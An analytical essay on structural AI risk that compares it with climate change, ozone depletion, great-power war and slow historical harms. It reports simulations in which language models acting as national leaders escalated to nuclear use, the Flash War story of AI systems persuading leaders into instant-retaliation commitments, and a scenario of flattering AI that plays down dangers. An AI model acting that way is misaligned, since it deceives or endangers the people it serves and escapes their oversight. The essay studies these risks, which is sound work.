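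The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports. The UN Environment Programme expects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

Each contribution to this total is tiny. The UN report estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's level, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. In 2025 the United States increased its greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than any other country. At the same warming per tonne, that increase will warm the world by about 0.00007°C. Avoiding it would have cost Americans money and brought them no benefit they could notice.

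Climate change also passes the one-actor test more clearly than the Uber crash or the Hugging Face incident. China, the largest emitter, produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions. The world can emit about another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it reaches 1.5°C of warming. If China stopped burning fossil fuels today and everyone else carried on, those 150 billion tonnes would last a little under five years instead of three and a half.

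### The commons game

A simple game shows why actors may fail to prevent a shared harm even when they know about it. Each of n actors can do something that gains it 1 unit and causes 10 units of harm, split equally among the whole group. An actor that goes ahead gains 1 unit and bears 10/n units of the harm it causes, whatever the others do.

With 100 actors, each actor's share of the harm from its own act is 0.1, so all of them act. Each gains 1 but loses 0.1 from every one of the 100 acts, and ends at −9. They could all predict this result and still act, because an actor that held back would give up 1 to avoid losing 0.1. With three actors, the share is about 3.3, so none acts and each ends at 0. The threshold is ten actors, where the share equals the gain.

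A partial agreement among the 100 would be fragile. If 11 held back while the other 89 went ahead, the 11 would each end at −8.9, slightly better than the −9 each would get if all 100 went ahead. But the 89 would each end at −7.9, and any of the 11 could gain 0.9 by leaving the agreement. Climate treaties have the same weakness, and the United States has now left the Paris Agreement.

The number of decisive actors in AI depends on the danger. Only a few companies, in a few countries, build the most capable systems. If the main danger is that one of them builds something it can't control, the situation resembles the game with three actors. The Production Web is closer to the game with 100, since its danger comes from many companies replacing their managers. Governments could reduce the number of decision-makers by binding all the companies in their territory, as long as they didn't then compete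 to attract those companies with laxer rules.

The number could also grow. In the discussion of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader expected algorithms and hardware to keep improving even if governments halted all large training runs, so that within ten years small private data centres, and eventually home computers, could run AI capable of improving itself. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines to maintain the halt.

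Having only three actors doesn't guarantee restraint either. If leaders give harm that arrives after they leave office only a quarter of its weight, the harm to each actor counts as about 0.8 instead of 3.3, and all three go ahead.

The game also leaves out rivalry. Suppose an actor loses a further 4 if it holds back while any rival goes ahead. When both rivals go ahead, joining them yields −9 and holding back yields about −10.7. When both hold back, going ahead yields about −2.3 and holding back yields 0. It is then stable for all the actors to hold back and also for all of them to go ahead, and the outcome depends on what they expect of one another. If an actor that went ahead alone also won a prize worth more than about 2.3, universal restraint would no longer be stable.

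The game also assumes that the actors agree about the risk. If one of the three thinks the harm to the group is 2 instead of 10, it expects to bear only about 0.7 itself and goes ahead. The other two then follow because of the penalty for falling behind, although both know the true harm. A larger group is more likely to include an actor that makes this mistake. If each actor independently has a 10% chance of making it, the chance that at least one does is 27% among three actors and almost 100% among 100.

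### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

Carl Shulman expected governments facing imminent extinction to treat AI more like nuclear weapons than like climate change, because their leaders' own lives would be at stake. Wanting to live would be reason enough for leaders to try to prevent extinction, whereas good climate policy requires them to impose costs now, largely for the sake of foreigners and people not yet born.

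This exposes a weakness in using the commons game to model extinction. The game divides the harm among the actors, but a leader who causes everyone's death dies too, no matter how many other leaders there are. The number of actors still matters, because it affects how much danger each one adds. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if everyone goes ahead, and each act carries equal and independent risk. The risk from each act is then about 0.7% with 100 actors, which some people would accept for a fortune, and about 21% with three, which far fewer would accept. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest if a handful of governments make the decision.

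Self-preservation gives companies a stronger reason to accept regulation when a danger is sudden than when it is slow. Critch and Russell compare a future AI industry with the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. The tobacco industry was similar for many years. Critch and Russell warn that an AI industry could resist in the same way, only much faster. But oil executives can expect to retire before the worst of the warming, and the oil their companies produce next year won't kill them. Executives would have a much stronger reason to accept regulation if they believed a forecast that their own product would kill them within five years.

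Leaders would also need to recognise which decisions were dangerous. A nuclear launch is obvious, but a society that hands its decisions to machines step by step may never take a step that looks dangerous. Another reader of Critch's essay pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader expected the harder problems to be agreeing that extinction was coming and on policies to prevent it, and hoped that AI could help with both.

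Most governments accept the cause of warming, yet emissions remain near their peak, which gives some reason to doubt that agreement about AI risk would be enough. But those governments have never faced a credible forecast that warming would soon kill their own leaders.

### The ozone layer

Countries have dealt successfully with one global pollutant. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty controls.

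Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the ozone treaty as evidence that countries can cooperate to limit technology's unintended effects even when they see each other as competitors. But ozone depletion was an easier problem than global warming in almost every respect, and AI resembles both problems in some ways.

| | Ozone layer | Warming | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Every economy, with about three-quarters of emissions from the G20 | Few leading developers, but many firms that use their systems |
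| Substitutes | Available for most uses within years | Good for electricity and cars, weaker for steel and aviation | Safer systems, if they can compete |
| Cost of stopping | Small | Large, but falling | Possibly very large, including lost military advantage |
| Clarity of harm | A visible hole and more skin cancer | Well-measured warming, with damage spread over decades | Disputed, with no agreed measure |

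In the commons game, a substitute reduces the gain from doing harm. A company that can sell a different refrigerant loses little by giving up CFCs. The benefits to a single large country were also unusually big. American officials' estimates implied that the United States would gain more than it spent by cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would die from skin cancer. Under the treaty, members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Countries that stayed out therefore didn't get the advantage that the 89 outsiders have in the game.

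Substitutes are starting to help with warming too. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before, according to Global Carbon Budget. Half of the emissions these technologies avoid are in China. The climate record is therefore less bleak than the basic game, in which every actor keeps doing harm indefinitely.

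A substitute for dangerous AI would be a system that is about as cheap and capable but leaves people in control. If alignment research could produce one, companies would give up little by choosing it, and a largely technical remedy would ease a competitive problem. That possibility counts against the remedy reading of the claim. However, a new refrigerant keeps food just as cold as a CFC did, while a company that waits for human approval may always be slower than one that doesn't. If removing people both causes the harm and makes the product competitive, no substitute will be equally good.

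Monitoring would also be harder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that an international norm needs a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. Negotiators in Montreal could set limits in tonnes of named chemicals. Governments could perhaps count AI chips in a similar way, but they have no comparable unit for measuring how much control people hand over to machines.

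### Where AI and climate change differ

In some ways, AI is a harder problem than climate change. It changes much faster than the climate, which leaves institutions less time to respond. It is also harder to measure. Scientists put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level. Nobody can measure nearly as precisely how much influence people have already lost to AI, and the few attempts have covered chatbot conversations or used no data about who holds power.

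AI could also weaken the people who would have to correct it. Warming doesn't take away a government's ability to tax carbon. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing the income, votes and public attention they could have used to change course. Critch and Russell give the example of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then protect the trees because they can't live without them. Societies depend on fossil fuels in a similar way, but they still decide how to use them, whereas AI might come to make such decisions itself.

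AI's supply chain makes it easier to control than fossil fuels, because a government that wanted to restrict advanced chips would have far fewer suppliers to deal with. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Oil, coal and gas come from many countries, often from state-owned producers. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change*, governments control 14 of the 20 largest oil and gas companies and, directly or through state firms, roughly 80% of oil reserves.

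The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, uses these figures to argue that climate change has no villains. But state ownership only moves the responsibility from shareholders to governments. Critch and Russell's classification includes both diffused responsibility, which the Production Web illustrates, and "willful indifference", in which a particular organisation foresees harm and permits it for profit or influence. Warming as a whole fits the category of diffused responsibility, while an oil company that understands the damage and fights regulation shows willful indifference. Some companies have done a great deal to prolong the harm, even though none could end it alone. Climate change is therefore weaker support for the no-culprit reading than it first appears.

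Identifying which companies are responsible for addressing an AI risk may not lead them to acknowledge it. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the risks that companies acknowledge with experts' judgements of who is responsible for addressing each one, and found no apparent relationship. This doesn't show whether the companies neglect those risks, since a company can work on a risk without acknowledging it, or acknowledge it and do nothing.

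The comparison is weakest on the size of the harm. According to Mail & Guardian, the UN report warns that even slightly more warming makes permanent harm to coral reefs, ice sheets, permafrost and ocean currents more likely, and that people would suffer badly too. Yet most climate scientists don't forecast human extinction. Warming is good evidence that millions of people can knowingly cause severe and partly permanent damage that almost none of them wants. Anyone arguing that AI could cause an existential catastrophe also has to explain why the damage would continue until people died out or permanently lost control. In the Production Web, machines use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, but climate change provides no precedent for that step.

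## War between great powers

Nuclear war is a closer precedent for human extinction than climate change is. A few governments have weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests for years. Such a war wouldn't require a misaligned AI system or a terrorist. It's less clear how much AI would add to this danger, which has existed since the 1950s.

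### The ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still fire after suffering a nuclear attack. A government that trusts these forces can afford to wait in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could weaken that trust. Better analysis of sensor data might let a state track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. Its rival would then have a reason to escalate before it lost its weapons, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI could contribute to a war in this way even if neither side used autonomous weapons.

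To disarm an enemy completely, an attacker would need to be nearly certain of finding and destroying each weapon. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers in separate places, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the attacker would have only a 0.6% chance of destroying all 100. It would need a 99.3% chance against each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all.

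That sum treats the launchers as independent. A new way of tracking submarines could expose all of them at once, and a cyberattack could stop launch orders from reaching any of them. AI would therefore threaten deterrence mainly by making a whole force fail together. A government could also escalate because it wrongly believed its forces were exposed, much as European leaders in 1914 may have overrated the advantage of attacking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is, and they argue for it without citing a case in which it has happened.

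### A rival's decisive lead

A state might also attack to stop a rival from building AI so powerful that nobody else could catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would sabotage such a project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking dominance.

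Before attacking, leaders would have to believe that their rival was close to success and that an attack would do more than delay it. They would also have to think nuclear retaliation unlikely, or less bad than losing. Data centres are easy to find, but bombing them might not achieve much because a developer can keep copies of a trained model elsewhere.

The record of preventive attacks is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to reply with. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but the United States didn't attack. On one account, though, Germany went to war in 1914 partly to fight before Russia finished rearming.

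The gap between the leading countries may also be too small at present for this route to war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a nuclear war, but that would change if its leaders came to see the gap as permanent.

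### Chips and Taiwan

China claimed Taiwan long before AI mattered, so AI can only change the odds of a war over the island. AI has made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable, but China couldn't count on capturing a working supply, because an invasion would probably wreck the factories or cut them off from the foreign machines and materials they need. China also risks losing the chips it buys from these factories, which gives it a reason not to invade, but export controls weaken that reason by limiting what it can buy. A catastrophe would still require the United States to defend Taiwan and the fighting to become nuclear.

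The United States and China have recently been in dispute over chips, but it is unclear how far this has changed the chance of war. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved.

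### Flash War

Machines could also make military decisions faster than people can review them. Bob Work's remark about adversaries operating at machine speed explains why a state might accept this even if it knew the risks. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a short story, Flash War, about where this could lead.

In one scenario, countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, both countries set their systems to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the second version, people monitor the output, but they have public orders to retaliate if their system reports an attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, the team monitoring it retaliates, and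 everyone dies.

In the second version, keeping a person in the loop may not be enough if that person only passes on the machine's conclusion. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. He had a few minutes to think and was willing to doubt the computer.

Critch accepts that one could call these wars accidents, and that better detection would make them less likely. But he thinks they also have a structural cause, since the malfunction is fatal only because each country deters massive threats with massive threats. He says a slower war would give peacemakers more time, though it could still end in extinction if both sides kept building robots to kill each other's citizens.

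In the discussion below the essay, another participant proposed a version in which nobody knowingly takes a huge risk. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that try to serve them but are bad at bargaining. The systems commit to retaliating instantly and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest strategy. Then something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for people to stop it.

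Shulman doubted that leaders would need to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or would choose to. He expected AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining could still fail and destroy both sides, but on average the outcome shouldn't be a surprise, because the AI would have warned of it with well-calibrated probabilities.

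The participant replied that leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it was also good at war. Rivalry could make them deploy it before checking, and armies have trusted overconfident bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not do so during a fast war for fear of putting themselves at a decisive disadvantage.

Shulman's objection is strong when a war would surprise everyone, but an accurate forecast doesn't prevent a war if leaders accept the risk. If a system has a 1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake, and leaders tolerate this because their rival has a similar system, the chance of war over 50 years is about 39%.

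Leaders might also give up control on purpose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automation backs them, because people have less control and can't easily cancel the retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system in the 1980s, but by most accounts it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. That one case supports Shulman's view that governments stop short of complete delegation.

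### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave in the place of national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave models control of invented countries and found that the models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, Lamparth's models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

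Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led nuclear superpowers in a setting loosely modelled on the Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

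Each model held one side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. Payne's main text attributes the other two to the accident rule, though some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's choices. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident escalated that to all-out war. Similarly, the malfunction in Flash War is fatal because of what both sides have prepared.

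The models never chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

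The games also bear on Shulman's expectation that capable systems would forecast well. Models usually predicted their opponents accurately, but they made some of their worst mistakes just before the end. In one game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted a lesser move. These errors suggest that a system can identify a danger and still leave it out of its forecast, though they don't refute Shulman, who was imagining much stronger advisers.

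There are good reasons not to treat these rates as predictions about states. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas the models did so in most of their games. The models had nothing to lose from a simulated nuclear strike. All of Payne's games produced a winner, but real crises can end in a bargain, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Real leaders also have to deal with allies, generals and voters. Finally, 21 games between three models is a small sample, and a slightly different prompt might change the results.

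Payne argues that simulations help strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. For now, his results are better evidence about the advice a leader might get from such a model than about what the leader would do with it. They are also a reason to test military AI in long crises with deadlines, since GPT-5.2 looked almost passive when it had no deadline.

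### How much risk war adds

The risk that AI adds through war is roughly the yearly chance of a great-power war, multiplied by the proportional increase due to AI, the number of years, and the chance that such a war is catastrophic. For illustration, suppose the yearly chance of war is 0.5%, AI raises it by half for 20 years, and each war has a 5% chance of being catastrophic. AI then adds 0.05 to the expected number of wars and 0.25 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

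Historical data on war lead to a similar estimate. Cirillo and Taleb put the average gap between wars that kill more than 5 million people at 93 years, which is a rate of 1.1% a year. Killing a tenth of humanity today would mean about 800 million deaths, 160 times that threshold. If their rule for large wars holds over that range, about 3.4% of wars above 5 million deaths would be that bad. Raising the rate by half for 20 years would add about 0.37 percentage points to the risk of such a war. For a war that kills half of humanity, the same calculation gives about 0.12 points.

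Both calculations use a guess that AI would raise the chance of war by half, which no published study establishes. AI could even lower the chance of war if AI advisers warned leaders away from disaster or helped countries monitor treaties. The formula also assumes that AI does not change how deadly wars are. If AI raised the chance of war by half and also doubled the chance that a war was catastrophic, from 5% to 10%, the added risk in the first example would be 1 percentage point instead of 0.25.

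To turn this into a share of all AI catastrophe, we need forecasts of the other dangers. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, about risks up to 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 2.1% chance that AI would. For extinction, the figures were 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. Nuclear specialists gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe on that scale and 0.55% for extinction by nuclear weapons, while AI specialists gave 12% and 3% for the same outcomes from AI.

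If AI raises nuclear risk by half, it accounts for a third of the new total. The table adds that third to the forecasters' estimate of AI risk and shows what share of the sum comes from war. It also shows an extreme case in which AI accounts for all nuclear risk.

| Forecasters | Part of nuclear risk due to AI | War's share if a tenth of humanity dies | War's share if humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
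| Superforecasters | One third | 38% | 6% |
| Specialists | One third | 18% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | All | 65% | 16% |
| Specialists | All | 40% | 15% |

War's share of the risk falls steeply as the threshold rises, because forecasters expect most nuclear wars to leave many survivors but think an AI catastrophe is more likely to kill everyone. Even in the extreme case, war accounts for no more than about a sixth of the extinction risk. These shares are rough because the forecasts are four years old, some forecasters may have counted a nuclear war started by AI as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe, and a future war could also involve engineered viruses or armies of drones.

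War is an even smaller share of the risk in Christiano's 2023 list if we count losses other than death. His 9 points for deaths not caused by takeover cover terrorism as well as war, so war can make up at most 45% of his futures in which most people die, and at most 20% of those in which humanity irreversibly messes up its future, unless war also causes some of his other bad outcomes. For someone who shares his 22% estimate for takeover, the 0.25 points in the first example would be only about 1% of the sum of the two.

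### Whether a chosen war is structural

A nuclear war may not involve misuse of AI, even though someone usually has to order it. A leader might launch missiles because AI has made the missiles vulnerable to attack, without using AI at all. But a leader who conquers a neighbour with autonomous weapons does misuse AI, even if rivalry between states made the conquest tempting.

The one-actor test separates these cases better than the question of intent. If a state's missiles are vulnerable, a more peaceful leader would face much the same pressure to fire early, whereas a war of conquest might never happen under a different leader. Gemini's choice of all-out war is harder to classify. It came in a scenario about first strikes, so the situation probably contributed. But Claude never went that far in any of its games, so who is in charge can evidently matter even under strong pressure.

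Whether war counts as structural also depends on how the claim is read. Nearly every great-power war fits the competition reading, since it involves at least two powers that fear each other or want something from each other. The no-culprit reading excludes wars of conquest, and perhaps any war that somebody knowingly starts. On the tournament's figures, including or excluding war could change the structural total by 18 to 38 percentage points for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, but by only about 6 for extinction.

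### Talks between the United States and China

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council to an "AI Dialogue", but both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next session in November.

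The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he also expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would rule out the first version of Flash War but not the second, in which people follow a faulty report.

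On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet taken place, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers was a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

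At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims the two leaders agreed on basic safety limits, but the other reports of the meeting don't mention an agreement. McGuire had said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

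Military contacts may matter as much as the AI talks. China's defence ministry said the Chinese and US armed forces held the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026).

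An incident channel would be most useful for accidents. In Payne's games, only the side that escalated by accident knew it was an accident, and a trusted channel could let it tell the other side. But a state planning a surprise attack could also claim that its first move was an accident, so the other side would need a way to check. The channel would also have to work within the few minutes that a missile warning allows. It would do little about vulnerable missiles or fear of a rival's lasting dominance, because in those cases each side may fully understand the other's position and still have a reason to attack.

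## Whether slow harms leave time for correction

A harm that builds up over years gives people time to notice it and change course, whereas they might have no chance to respond if an AI system seized power overnight. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson uses this difference to argue that work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He expects researchers to understand the problem much better once it has begun, when they may also have powerful AI to help them. They would also face less opposition than if they were trying to stop a power-seeking AI or a would-be dictator. And if everyone stood to lose all their influence, everyone would have a very strong reason to prevent it.

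Whether he is right depends on whether people can notice the harm, agree on a response and carry it out before lock-in, the point after which the people harmed can no longer reverse it. Even a slow harm can reach that point if the response takes longer.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest argument that there will be enough time. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them. Methods can improve suddenly while adoption stays slow, because adoption requires people to change their habits and firms to reorganise.

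The main precedent cited for slow adoption is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on real roads are too dangerous for a system to learn quickly by making them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

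Slow adoption gives regulators a chance to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators usually succeed. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation all went through races to the bottom on safety, because companies could leave the cost of accidents to workers and customers, who couldn't easily judge the danger in advance. The races ended once the law made companies bear that cost. The market sometimes helps too. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads in self-driving cars, while Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

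For harms that regulators fail to prevent, the essay recommends resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Its proposals include setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers, supporting a free press, and spreading control among many institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, because it is hard to enforce and leaves everyone dependent on a few companies' models.

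Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, loss of trust and democratic decline are much more important than a takeover, though unlikely to be existential. They also admit that correction has gone badly with social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more reliant on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do, whereas investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They leave out military AI altogether.

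AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more narrowly that a change can start gradually and still be unlike earlier ones.

By the spring of 2026, labour-market evidence had not settled whether slow harms leave time for correction. In May, Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that Thompson agrees AI's effects on work have been slow, since economic growth is average and American unemployment is below 5%, but is far more worried about AI-assisted attacks. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations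 to adopt anything. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies better to the Production Web or gradual disempowerment than to misuse.

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee enough time to correct a harm. The time available depends on how fast adoption grows and on the gap between the level at which people notice the harm and the level at which they can't undo it. Suppose people notice once AI does 60% of all work and can't undo the harm once it does 80%. They have ten years to respond if AI's share grows by two percentage points a year, but only two years if it grows by ten points a year. If nobody notices until 78%, even the slower pace leaves only one year.

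### Noticing the harm

Asbestos shows how late people can notice a slow harm. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. Britain made its first asbestos regulations in 1931 and banned the last permitted type in 1999. Part of the delay was biological, because mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure. Researchers established the link only in 1960, when millions of people had already inhaled the dust and no law could reverse their exposure.

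People might also notice disempowerment late, because its first effects would look like success. In the 80,000 Hours profile *Gradual Disempowerment*, financial firms with AI outperform their competitors, politicians with AI advisers win elections and keep voters happy, and their rivals copy them. Problems appear only once the systems are optimizing for measures of success that no longer match what is good for people. Anyone who warned of this early would have to persuade others while profits were rising and voters were satisfied.

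Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right, by monitoring how people use AI, requiring companies to report failures and funding research on harms. This would help most with harms like social media's, where people have disputed cause and effect for years. But governments need to start collecting such data early, because a decline in people's influence would be hard to prove without a record of how much they had before.

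AI could also help people notice slow harms, provided they want to know. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies in a world where slightly misaligned systems give their users an advantage. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Rigorous studies find that these systems reason worse about such dangers, but most people take the findings as an attack on their status. Anyone who wants the truth can still get it, but the people who take the studies seriously use less AI and start fewer companies, so they own a shrinking part of the economy and end up with little influence. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected.

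### Agreeing and acting

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924, fumes from its lead additive killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey. New York City banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the maker suspended sales nationwide. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

The slower harm came from exhaust fumes, which exposed almost everyone to lead. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the poisoning would be so gradual that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. For decades afterwards, the industry paid for most of the research on whether lead was safe. The federal government set its first limits in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Health was only part of the reason. Carmakers, a powerful industry, needed unleaded fuel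 because lead ruined the catalytic converters they began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet smog rules.

Financial regulation followed a similar pattern. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the US agency that oversees futures markets, proposed looking into rules for derivatives that firms traded privately with each other. Congress exempted most of them from regulation in 2000. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress took only 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulated these markets along with much else in finance. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

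| Harm | Early warning | First substantial national rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 33 years |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1925 | 1973 | 48 years |
| Private derivatives in the United States | 1998 | 2010 | 12 years |

The three cases show that a correct, public warning can go unheeded for decades. They were chosen for their delays, so we can't infer the usual delay from them, and governments took only 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. In the petrol and derivatives cases, a sudden disaster got a much faster response than the gradual build-up of harm did.

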